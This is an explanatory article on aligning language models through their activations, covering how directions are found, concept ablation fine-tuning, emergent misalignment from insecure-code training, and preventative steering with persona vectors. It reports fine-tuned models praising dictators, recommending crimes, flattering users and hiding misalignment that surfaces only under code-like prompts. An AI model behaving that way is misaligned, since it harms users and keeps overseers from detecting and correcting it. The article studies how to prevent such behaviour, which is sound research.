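# Aligning language models by training on identified subspaces of their activations

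## What an activation subspace is and how training can act on it

A large language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, the last of which predicts the next token. The list at one layer and one token position is an activation. Researchers can interpret some of an activation's content. For example, a particular weighted sum of its numbers may rise whenever a text concerns a certain bridge, or whenever the model is about to refuse a request. Developers normally align a model (get it to behave as they intend) by training it on examples of good answers or rewarding it for giving them. Training on identified subspaces adds a step in which researchers first find where in the activations a trait, a refusal or a word shows up. They then use that location in the training.

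### Directions in the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and their layers have a convenient additive structure. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the activation after layer ℓ as a running total (leaving aside a rescaling step between layers):

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

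Here h_0 is the starting vector for the token. Each layer adds two vectors to it: the output of an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. The running total is the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, what one layer adds stays available to later layers until one of them cancels it, and an edit at one layer reaches all the later ones.

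A list of d numbers is also a point in a space of d dimensions, and the difference between two points gives a direction. For example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "woman" gives the direction from "man" to "woman". In some models, adding the same difference to "king" gives a point close to "queen", so the difference seems to represent gender whichever word it is added to. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the current interest in directions partly to this finding. It also reports that the finding was fragile, with one well-known set of word vectors scoring 75% on an early test of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

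The linear representation hypothesis generalizes the example. It holds that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction v in activation space, that the overlap vᵀh (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up) measures how strongly the concept is present in the activation h, and that adding v to h makes the model behave as if more of the concept were present. The strong form of the hypothesis covers every concept a model uses and is false, since days of the week, for instance, lie on a circle. The weak form covers only some concepts and has plentiful supporting evidence, but Lee and colleagues complain that a claim about "some" concepts is hard to refute. They want each claim tied to one model, one layer, one concept and one dataset. A small model trained on the board game Othello shows why. Linear classifiers on its activations distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy,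 but "my stone" from "your stone" with 99% accuracy, so the information was present under a different description from the one the researchers had first tried.

One direction is often not enough. A subspace is the set of all combinations of several directions, and its rank is the number of independent ones. Barez and colleagues describe the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model stores many more concepts than its activations have dimensions. If so, the concepts' directions cannot all be at right angles, and an edit along one slightly affects the concepts whose directions overlap with it. The direction that best detects a concept may also differ from the one the model uses to write it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives a two-dimensional example in which the written vectors for "cat" and "happy" overlap, so the perfect detector for "cat" is at right angles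 to "happy" and therefore points somewhat away from "cat" itself. A method that finds good detectors may therefore find poor directions for editing.

### Four ways to find a direction

Most searches for a subspace begin with a set of contrasting texts, such as the same question paired with a compliant answer and with a refusal. The researcher runs both through the model and records the activations.

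The simplest method takes the mean activation over the texts that show the concept and subtracts the mean over those that do not:

v = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋)

The method assumes that the concept's direction joins the centers of the two groups, as *SwordBench* (2026) notes in comparing such methods on image models. The two groups of texts must also differ in nothing else on average. If the refusals are all shorter than the compliant answers, the direction will partly reflect length. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that adding the mean difference turns negative activations into their positive partners with the smallest average squared error of any single vector. The proof doesn't cover behavior, but the mean difference also worked best in their experiments. On multiple-choice questions about refusal, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model gave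 the target answer 90% of the time with the mean difference added, against 80% with a direction from a classifier and 64% with one from principal components. The mean difference also did best on six other behaviors.

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which activations, or the differences between paired activations, vary most. In practice, researchers stack the vectors into a matrix and apply singular value decomposition, whose leading vectors are at right angles to each other and have length one. The first k of them define a subspace of rank k, so this is the usual way to go from a single direction to a subspace. The method assumes that the concept is the main source of variation, which is often untrue. Im and Li describe an idealized dataset in which every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector. The mean difference recovers that vector exactly,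 but principal component analysis of the differences finds nothing, because the usual step of subtracting the mean leaves no variation. Skipping that step fixes this particular failure. A principal component also has an arbitrary sign, which matters when adding the direction but not when removing it. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) notes that researchers must use labeled examples to determine the sign.

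A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label, such as "honest" or "dishonest", from an activation. A linear probe computes wᵀh + b, and w is the direction. With many classes, w becomes a matrix, and singular value decomposition again extracts a subspace from it. The method assumes that a flat boundary separates the labeled groups. It also relies on the labels, and a probe can score well by using anything that predicts them, including memorized pairings of words and labels. Careful researchers therefore repeat the training with random labels for comparison. A bigger problem is that a concept the probe can read may not affect what the model does. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to remove the direction the probe found and see whether the model's behavior changes. Lee and colleagues also distinguish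 between forming a representation and using it. This distinction matters for training because acting on an unused direction is unlikely to change the model's behavior.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels to begin with. An SAE is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors out of a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m, with nearly all z_j equal to zero

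Each d_j is the direction of one "feature". Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients z, and the dictionary usually has many times more entries than the activation has dimensions. A person or another model then names each feature based on the texts that activate it. Researchers at Anthropic found a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet this way, and increasing its activation made the model bring up the bridge in its answers. The method assumes that activations are sparse sums. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that each SAE design also makes its own assumptions about how concepts are arranged relative to each other, and can miss concepts that are arranged differently.

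An SAE's features may partly reflect the SAE rather than the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. In the more realistic setting, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those directions, although they explained 71% of the variance. On real models, SAEs with some components frozen at or near random values did about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and targeted edits (0.73 against 0.72). *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering and concept detection, also found that simple baselines outperformed SAEs. An SAE direction can still be useful in training, but the evidence for that has to come from the training result, because a persuasive feature label is weak evidence.

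### Removing and adding

Once a subspace is in hand, the edits are short. Let the columns of a matrix V be k directions of length one at right angles to each other. To project the subspace out of an activation, one computes

h′ = h − V Vᵀ h

The product Vᵀh gives the k overlaps, multiplying by V turns them back into a vector inside the subspace, and the subtraction takes that vector away. If the columns of V are not at right angles, this formula removes the wrong amount, so one first replaces them with an equivalent set that is. For steering along a single direction, the formula is

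h′ = h + a v

where a sets the strength and may be negative.

If h = (3, 1, 2) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one, their overlap is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.6. The part of h along v is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.56, 2.08, 0), and subtracting it leaves h′ = (1.44, −1.08, 2). The overlap of h′ with v is 0.864 − 0.864 = 0, so the part along v has been fully removed. The third number stays the same because v's third number is 0. Steering the original h with a = 2 instead gives (4.2, 2.6, 2) and raises the overlap from 2.6 to 4.6.

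*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats adding a direction as a test of whether it is sufficient to produce a behavior, and removing it as evidence on whether the behavior needs it. Projecting out a direction v sets an activation's overlap with v to zero, which need not mean that the concept is absent. If neutral texts have an average overlap of 2 with v, an activation with overlap zero is as far from that average as one with overlap 4. The choice of zero point can matter a good deal. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of locating concepts with many members, such as animals or countries, and found that subspaces shifted away from the origin steered more reliably than unshifted ones. Most of the advantage came from the shift and little from the choice of directions.

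### From a running edit to a trained change

All of this can happen while a finished model runs. Code intercepts the activation at some layer, edits it and passes it on. Turning the code off restores the original model. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) consider this reversibility a main advantage of steering over changing the weights, the fixed numbers a model learns in training. For alignment, reversibility is also a weakness, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the edit.

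Fine-tuning changes the weights. It takes an already trained model and continues training on a smaller dataset: the model predicts the tokens of each example, a loss measures how wrong the predictions are, and an optimizer nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Doing this to all the weights is expensive and can damage unrelated skills, so most of the experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains only a small addition to it:

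W′ = W + B A

For a square matrix W with 5,120 rows, a LoRA adapter of rank 32 consists of a 5,120 × 32 matrix B and a 32 × 5,120 matrix A. Together, B and A have 327,680 trainable numbers, compared with about 26 million in W. The adapter can stay separate or be merged permanently into W.

One kind of run-time activation edit can be made permanent in the weights without training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) shows that projecting a unit vector r out of the residual stream everywhere is exactly equivalent to replacing every matrix W that writes to the stream with W − r rᵀ W, because the edited matrices cannot write along r.

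An edit made during fine-tuning works less directly. Suppose the training code projects V out at some layer on every example. The loss then depends only on what is left of the activation, so by the chain rule the gradient passed back to the earlier layers is (I − V Vᵀ) g, where g is the gradient arriving from the later layers and I is the identity matrix. This gradient has no component inside the subspace, so training does not push the earlier layers to write more of the concept there, and the model has to learn from the data by other means. After training, the researchers delete the edit and keep the weights. They then have to test whether the concept stays away, because the algebra does not guarantee it. The optimizer may have found a second set of directions for the concept, and the later layers can again read whatever is written along V.

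Adding a direction works differently. If the training data push the model toward a bad trait and the edit already produces that trait, training should shift the weights less toward it, and the model should show less of the trait once the edit is removed.

The experiments bring a located subspace into training at five points:

- Remove it from the activations while fine-tuning runs.
- Add it to the activations while fine-tuning runs, and stop adding it afterwards.
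- Penalize it, by adding to the loss a term that grows with the overlap or with a probe's score.
- Build a weight change from it, so that the subspace fixes which changes to the weights are possible.
- Train on related text that changes what the subspace contains, with no edit to the activations at all. The main instance relies on the J-lens, a method that finds for each token the direction disposing a model to say it.

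### Emergent misalignment

Several of the experiments try to prevent the failure described in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and gives no warning. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming, even though the training data contained nothing of that kind.

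To measure the effect, a second model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates as 20% of answers on 8 selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance. Many later papers use the 8 selected questions, which Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out the original team picked after the fact for "showcasing interesting behavior". Those questions are sensitive to differences between two versions of a model, but the 6% is a better estimate of how often a fine-tuned model misbehaves, though it also depends on the questions.

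The original paper's most informative result came from a control in which the user in the training examples asks for the same vulnerable code for a security class. Training on these examples produces far less broad misalignment, so the code alone cannot be the cause. The natural reading is that fine-tuning on vulnerabilities the user neither asked for nor was told about shifts the model's picture of what sort of assistant it is. Such a shift would affect every topic, which is why researchers hope to find a subspace behind it.

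Later work has found the phenomenon less consistently. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but of 12 open-weight models only two, both above 200 billion parameters, showed it on both of the random seeds they tried. It also appeared late in training. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill the run was meant to teach. Early stopping takes almost no extra work, so a subspace method ought to beat it. Later results also weaken the educational control. In Nadaf's fine-tunes of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the insecure-code versions gave 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers and the educational versions 4.5–8.0%, the reverse of the expected order. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that a GPT-4.1 model trained on the educational data becomes misaligned when a prompt mentions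 educational purposes, as the training prompts had.

### What a convincing experiment needs

If projecting out a subspace during fine-tuning eliminates the misaligned answers, the subspace may have carried the bad trait, or any interference with the activations might have disrupted the training. A matched random control distinguishes these explanations by repeating the procedure with a random subspace of the same rank, or a random vector of the same length. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) ran this check on a direction that makes models decline to answer. Random directions of the same strength, almost exactly at right angles to the real one, produced no systematic change, so the size of the push did not explain the effect.

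For projections, a random subspace is a weaker control than it seems. In d dimensions, a random subspace of rank k contains on average only k/d of an activation's squared length. For rank 4 in 5,120 dimensions, that is less than a tenth of a percent, so projecting it out hardly affects the model. A subspace that researchers found by looking for large differences will usually contain much more. If projecting out the random subspace does no harm, that shows that projection itself isn't damaging, but not whether removing an equally large part of the activation from a subspace with an unrelated meaning would have worked just as well.

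Any loss of ability has to be measured separately. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, cites an edit to a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that raised the share of answers both true and informative from 30.5% to 42.3%, but raised the model's prediction error on ordinary web text from 2.16 to 2.41. Experiments during fine-tuning must also check whether the model still learned the task in the data, because a method that blocks all learning would prevent emergent misalignment but be useless.

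The evaluation questions should also be unlike the training data, because the concern is that behavior spreads beyond that data, and a model can easily pass tests that resemble its training examples. But such questions alone can miss misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. On the standard questions, misalignment stayed below 0.4%, even when nine tenths of the data was insecure code. They then asked the same questions but told the model to format its answer as a Python string, which slightly resembles the coding data. With only one fifth insecure code in the mixture, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned.

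A serious test therefore includes an attempt to bring the behavior back. Researchers can put cues from the training data into the prompt, as here, or fine-tune the repaired model on a little more bad data and measure how quickly the behavior returns. They can also add the removed direction back at run time. Such attempts can uncover misalignment that remains after ordinary safety training. In the same study, models fine-tuned on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat could look aligned on the standard questions but still become misaligned when the prompt contained cues from code.

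## Removing unwanted concepts during fine-tuning: concept ablation fine-tuning

In concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), a model trains on unaltered data while the training code projects a chosen subspace out of its activations. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* and tried it on the insecure-code data that cause emergent misalignment and on two multiple-choice tasks in which a misleading cue accompanies the right answer in every training example.

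CAFT is an attempt to handle cases where a model might behave well in every test and badly only in real use. Developers can usually address misbehavior they have seen by adding training examples of the right behavior, but in these cases they would have no bad answers to correct.

### From candidate directions to a trained model

The procedure has four steps:

1. Search the activations for directions that may carry unwanted concepts.
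2. Have a person read text on which each candidate is strongly active and mark the unwanted ones.
3. Fine-tune the original model, projecting the subspace spanned by the marked directions out of its activations on every forward pass.
4. Delete the projection and use the model as normal.

The researchers search for unwanted concepts using principal components and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The principal-component version starts with an ordinary fine-tune, which produces a misaligned model. The researchers run this model and the original on the same text and take the principal components of the differences between their activations. A person interprets a component by reading the passages with the highest and lowest projections onto it. In the SAE version, the researchers rank the features in several ways and read the passages that most activate the top ones.

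Both versions use text from the training data or from the fine-tuned model's answers to generic chat prompts, and nobody has to label those answers as good or bad. Neither version uses the test questions.

### Why training finds another solution

A model trained to write vulnerable code could become a malicious assistant in general or pick up a narrow coding habit. Both fit the training data, so the data alone don't determine which one training produces.

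Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, provide evidence that the broad change is a shortcut. In a general-purpose 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, they located a direction for a misaligned persona and measured how the training loss changes as activations move along it. The loss on insecure code fell with a slope of −0.52, compared with about zero for a random direction. But the slope on secure code was −0.37, so most of the effect is unrelated to vulnerabilities. They also showed that the narrow solution exists. Training LoRA adapters on insecure code led to 3.4% misaligned answers, while updating all the weights on the same data led to only 0.3% and still taught the models to write insecure code.

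Projection closes the shortcut. It leaves the earlier layers no reason to write into the subspace, and the later layers get no reason to read from it either. If a weight matrix W reads the projected activation h′, its gradient is δ h′ᵀ, where δ is the gradient at W's output. Multiplying by the subspace's directions V gives

δ h′ᵀ V = 0

because h′ has no part inside the subspace. The loss therefore never asks W to respond differently to those directions, and any improvement has to come from the rest of the activation.

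This argument applies only to what fine-tuning adds. If the original model already contains weights that turn the concept into bad behavior, projection leaves those weights as they are, and they can act again once the projection is removed. The argument also covers only the chosen directions. kh4dien and colleagues warn that the model may learn a different bad generalization that nobody anticipated, or that the subspace may be "leaky", meaning that the model finds another way to represent the same concept.

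### The insecure-code results

The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct on insecure code. Some of the directions they found responded to text about illegal activities, violence or secrets, and they projected out directions of this kind. CAFT with principal components reduced the rate of misaligned answers 18-fold in the Qwen model and 6-fold in the Mistral model. CAFT with SAE features reduced it less in both models.

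The introduction to the same post puts the reduction at tenfold. A comparison in Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, implies a factor of eight for the Qwen model. At such low rates the ratio is unstable (0.5% is 4 answers in 800), so it is safer to look at the rates themselves:

| Training of the Qwen coding model | Misaligned answers | Vulnerable code on the coding test |
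|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 39.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with SAE features | 2.4% | 87.3% |

The fine-tuning task is to write vulnerable code, so a higher figure in the last column is better. By this measure, CAFT kept 83% of what ordinary fine-tuning taught when it used principal components and 88% when it used SAE features. The CAFT rows probably come from the original experiments rather than a rerun, so small differences between rows are hard to interpret.

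A model that learns less from bad data will also be less misaligned, so the team compared CAFT with training on fewer insecure-code examples. The CAFT models were much less misaligned than the models trained on fewer examples at the same vulnerability score. This comparison matters most in practice because early stopping prevents much emergent misalignment with almost no drawback.

The other controls applied the same procedure to random principal components or SAE features, or to the top-ranked ones without anyone interpreting them. Both kinds of control reduced misalignment less than ablating the directions people had chosen. The top-ranked components are a demanding control because they capture the most variation in what fine-tuning changed. If CAFT worked only by deleting a lot of that change, ablating them should have reduced misalignment the most. These comparisons used the Qwen model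 with five random seeds.

### Two effects of one projection

Why the method works is less clear. In the discussion below *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, a reader objected that zero is an arbitrary value for the projection. If activations normally have a negative overlap with a misalignment direction, moving them to zero pushes the model toward misalignment during training, so the model has less need to learn the trait. Preventative steering, which adds the unwanted trait on purpose, relies on the same effect. CAFT might work for that reason rather than because it removes a concept.

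One of the researchers replied that any constant would do for their purpose, because a constant carries no information. But they accepted that the projection changes both the activations and the gradients, and tested each effect alone. The first variant subtracts the projection from the activations but treats the subtracted vector as a constant when computing gradients, so the gradients inside the subspace are not removed. This worked almost as well as full CAFT in one of the two models but had no effect in the other. In that second model, removing only the gradients inside the subspace, without changing the activations, recovered most of the benefit.

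They then replaced the projection with a constant push along the CAFT directions. The model that had needed only the activation edit improved when the push went the same way as CAFT's average push, and the other model improved when it went the opposite way. Both pushes had to be three to five times larger than the average projection to get close to the full effect. So zeroing the subspace may have acted as preventative steering in the first model, while in the second it may have pushed the wrong way and the improvement may have come from the blocked gradients. Two models are too few to predict which will happen in a third. The original description of CAFT, as removing a concept so that the model learns without it, fits the second model better than the first.

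### A misleading cue in every training example

The multiple-choice tasks test CAFT on training data that fit both the intended rule and an unintended one. In one task, the model picks the pronoun that fits a sentence grammatically. In the training set, the correct pronoun always matches the gender stereotype of the profession mentioned, but in the test set it always goes against the stereotype. In the other task, each prompt contains two questions, for example one about sports and one about sentiment, and the model should answer one and ignore the other. The two questions have the same answer in the training set but different answers in the test set.

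Filtering or reweighting such data cannot fix the problem. The cue and the intended rule agree in every example, so both rules fit equally well however the examples are selected or weighted. The developer has to add either new examples in which the two rules disagree or, as CAFT does, information from outside the data about which concept to ignore.

As a simple example, suppose a model predicts the right answer y, which is +1 or −1, using w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ stands for grammar and x₂ for gender. In training, x₁ = y and x₂ = 2y, so gender is the stronger signal. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero weights, ends at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4, which predicts 0.2y + 0.8y = y. In the test, x₁ is still y but x₂ = −2y, so the prediction is 0.2y − 0.8y = −0.6y, which always has the wrong sign. Projecting out x₂ during training instead gives w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, and the test answers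 are all correct, even after the projection is removed.

The example also shows the weakness mentioned earlier. Suppose the model starts with w₂ = 0.6 because it learned the stereotype before fine-tuning. Training with the projection doesn't change w₂, so once the projection is removed, the test prediction is y − 1.2y = −0.2y, which is wrong again.

In the experiments, models trained with ordinary fine-tuning followed the cue on the gender task and in most of the double-question settings. CAFT improved test accuracy, sometimes from near 0% to near 100%. SAE features worked better than principal components on these tasks, the reverse of the insecure-code result, so a developer can't know in advance which method will work better.

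In the group's earlier workshop paper, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, Casademunt et al. (2025) report that the method eliminated the gender cue but worked in only 10 of 16 double-question scenarios. One failure in the later work paired a question on subject–verb agreement with one on pronouns. The team struggled to find separate features for these closely related parts of grammar, and the method needs a direction for one that can be projected out while leaving the other intact.

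### Choosing the concept

CAFT doesn't need examples of good behavior, but someone has to recognize the unwanted concept, which takes a good deal of manual work. Automating the interpretation saved time but gave worse results than having people do it.

A more serious problem is that the researchers knew what they were looking for, because emergent misalignment was already a published finding when they searched the insecure-code model for suspicious directions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that the discovery of emergent misalignment came as a surprise, and that other side effects of fine-tuning may still be unknown. This objection can be partly answered, since a cautious developer who finds that training on code has shifted directions for violence and crime might well remove them without knowing what they would cause. But the same developer would miss a side effect that looks harmless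 or like part of the task. A fairer test would give the candidate directions to people who have not been told how the model misbehaves.

Two groups have since tried to replace human judgment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, select SAE features by their effects. They shortlist the features that change most between the original model and a misaligned fine-tune. They then steer with each one and keep those that both make the original model misbehave and make the misaligned model behave better. Penalizing random features, or features chosen only for how much they changed, reduced misalignment only partly or not at all. This agrees with CAFT's controls in suggesting that the largest changes are not necessarily the ones that cause the behavior. However, the steering test requires prompts that bring out the misbehavior, and CAFT was designed to avoid needing such prompts.

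Gilligan-Lee and colleagues use no labels. They fine-tune a LoRA adapter normally, take the leading singular vectors u and v of the weight change at each place where the adapter acts, and start again. During the second run they subtract from each weight gradient G its component along u vᵀ:

G′ = G − ⟨G, u vᵀ⟩ u vᵀ

where ⟨G, u vᵀ⟩ is the overlap of the two matrices. The activations stay untouched. They argue that this is the better place to intervene, because the original model may use the concept for legitimate purposes and only the new reliance on it is unwanted. On the Qwen coding model, their method left no misaligned answers and kept 92.3% vulnerable code after three passes through the data, better than CAFT on both measures. It depends on the assumption that the unwanted trait dominates the weight change. They prove that the singular vectors recover the trait if it is consistent across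 examples and much stronger than any single part of the task. When the task itself is simple and uniform, the leading direction could be the task.

### Tests on other models and data

Most later experiments also found a reduction, though often a smaller one. Drake and Eberstadt projected out a single persona direction while training a LoRA adapter on insecure code. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they projected out a random direction of matched size. Over three seeds, the rates among coherent prose answers were 0.8–2.0% with the persona direction and 5.1–10.0% with random ones. The experiment is a good control on the choice of direction, but it does not reproduce CAFT's search for directions without bad examples, because they derived the persona direction from answers to the same eight questions they used for testing.

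It is hard to judge how much projection weakened the trained skill in that experiment. The adapter trained with the persona direction removed wrote insecure code in 8.0% of cases, and the one with a random direction removed did so in 10.4%. Drake and Eberstadt take this to mean that the skill survived, but they report about 28% for ordinary fine-tuning. If the figures are comparable, projecting out either direction greatly reduced the skill.

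They also warn against treating removal as a general recipe. When they fully fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice and steered it away from the persona direction during training, misalignment rose from about 19% to 28%, and in a smaller model from about 24% to 50%. Random directions caused no such rise. Steering differs from CAFT, which uses projection. Nadaf notes, in discussing a related persona-subspace projection, that projection stops at zero overlap with the direction, whereas repeated subtraction can push the overlap far below zero. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used projection while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, and misalignment fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. The same procedure barely helped with a different side effect. Training on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit raised the model's probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics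 by 0.137 without projection and by 0.123 with it. The directions came from their label-free search, so these results are evidence about projection more than about CAFT with carefully chosen concepts.

Results for CAFT were less favorable in a broader comparison, *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which tested several methods in nine setups across five model families. The unwanted traits included flattery and hate speech as well as emergent misalignment. Each dataset also taught a wanted trait, such as answering in French, that was supposed to carry over to new topics. This would expose a method that blocks all generalization, which would look good in the insecure-code experiment because the wanted skill there applies only to code. On average, CAFT's trade-off between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one was worse than that of the best methods,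 but the confidence intervals are wide and the ranking varied a lot between setups.

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves a bias in the activations from which a researcher can identify the subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested CAFT as a way to reduce this bias. Projection at the middle layer during fine-tuning reduced it modestly, but a substantial part remained in every model.

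CAFT is also less convenient than changing the training schedule. Schreiber and Goldstein object that it requires a new SAE for each model and people to interpret the SAE's features, and that the original tests covered only two models. Only one version of CAFT uses SAEs, and the version without them worked better on insecure code. Both versions still need people to interpret the directions they find.

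### Whether the concept returns

Longer training is a natural way to find out whether a subspace leaks, since it gives the optimizer more time to find a way around the block. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried this with their penalty, which is a looser constraint than projection. They add a term to the training loss,

λ Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

summed over the chosen features that promote misalignment, where z is a feature's activation in the model being trained, z₀ its activation in the original model, and λ the strength of the penalty. A mirrored term covers features that fell as the model became misaligned. With 20 features in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one pass through a dataset of bad financial advice produced 40% misaligned answers without the penalty and 2.8% at the highest strength, where 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after the penalized one gave a similar reduction,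 from 38% to 3%, with incoherence near its normal level.

With further passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. It also returned when the later layers were frozen, so changes to those layers were not necessary for its return. Replacing the penalized layer's activations with the original model's at each generated token eliminated the misaligned answers, so the signal was still passing through that layer, along directions that had not been penalized. A second search at that layer found new features that could steer the model toward misalignment, and penalizing these together with the first 20 kept the rate of misaligned answers consistently lower.

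Gilligan-Lee and colleagues saw misalignment return in a similar way when they blocked gradients along a direction computed from labeled answers. After one pass through the insecure-code data, 0.6% of answers were misaligned, and after two passes, 3.3% were. Neither experiment used CAFT, but CAFT also blocks a fixed set of directions chosen before training, and projecting them out fully does not stop a model from representing the same concept along other directions.

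## Adding an unwanted trait during fine-tuning: persona vectors

Preventative steering adds the direction of an unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning, which is the opposite of the edit CAFT makes. The developers stop adding it when training ends. The method comes from a paper by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, which Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarizes. The post compares the method to a vaccine because a dose of "evil" during training makes the model less likely to pick up evil behavior from the data.

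### From a description to a vector

A persona vector is a mean difference, as in the simplest of the search methods described earlier, but software produces the contrasting texts. The input is the name of a trait and a short description of it. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, an independent study of the method, give the recipe:

1. A language model answers questions that tend to bring out the trait, under an instruction to display it. A second model discards answers that don't.
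2. The same is done for the opposite of the trait.
3. The model under study reads both sets of answers, and the researchers take the mean difference over the answer tokens at each layer.

The result is one vector per layer. The researchers check each vector by adding it to the model's activations as it runs and seeing whether the trait appears. Anthropic reports that this worked for evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts). The researchers used two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and also ran some experiments on politeness, apathy, humor and optimism.

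Unlike CAFT, this method needs nobody to interpret directions, but a developer must know in advance which trait to describe.

### Why adding a trait can prevent it

Anthropic's explanation is that the model no longer needs to change its personality to fit the training data, because the added vector already supplies the change. Some simple arithmetic shows what this implies. Let s₀ be the original model's average overlap with the trait direction and s* the overlap that best fits the training data. Steering adds an amount a during training, so the weights have to supply only the remaining change w:

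s₀ + w + a = s*

When the steering stops, the overlap is s₀ + w, which equals s* − a. Suppose s₀ = 0 and s* = 6. Fine-tuning without steering gives a final overlap of 6. Steering with a = 4 reduces it to 2, and a = 6 reduces it to 0, which means the weights have not moved along this direction. With a = 9 the overlap is −3, because training has changed the weights to counteract the vector.

This sketch includes only one direction, but it leads to two predictions that the vaccine comparison doesn't. Steering strongly toward a trait during training should push the trait below its original level, even on data that don't encourage it. Steering away from the trait during training should make it worse.

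Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, fine-tuned the Qwen model on correct medical answers and on answers it had generated itself, which leave it almost nothing to learn. With preventative steering, its sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from their normal levels to about zero. In Drake and Eberstadt's bad-medical-advice experiments, steering away from the trait raised misalignment for all three training seeds at both model sizes. They describe this result as the mirror image of preventative steering.

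Grant and colleagues looked at the training signal itself. They added the evil vector at layer 20 of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed evil training data, with a strength ε measured in multiples of the vector. Because the code adds εv at every token position t, the chain rule gives

dL/dε = Σ_t ⟨∇_{h_t} L, v⟩

where L is the training loss and the right-hand side adds up the gradient's overlap with v. While this sum is negative, more of the vector lowers the loss and the gradient pushes the activations further toward evil. Once it turns positive, the gradient pushes them back. The loss was lowest at a strength of about 0.75, which is therefore roughly the amount of "evil" that fits the data.

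Most of the protection came from exceeding that amount. The evil score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 91.7 after ordinary fine-tuning, 63.3 with the vector added at a strength of 1, 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9. At a strength of 2, the vector raised the loss about as much as a random vector of the same length. So the original explanation, that adding the vector removes the need for a change in the weights, applies only at smaller strengths. At larger ones, training teaches the model to counteract the vector.

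Preventative steering can therefore also treat a model that already has the trait. Grant and colleagues made a model evil, then trained it further on evil data. With preventative steering, it ended up 61 points less evil than with ordinary further training.

### What it prevents, and at what cost

An alternative to preventative steering is to fine-tune normally and subtract the vector whenever the finished model runs. Anthropic tried both methods on datasets built to induce bad traits. Some datasets displayed the trait openly, while others contained only narrow errors. Training on one of the narrow datasets, which had mistaken answers to school math problems, made the models more evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucination. Subtracting the vector at run time reversed the changes but lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Preventative steering limited the changes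 with little or no loss on MMLU.

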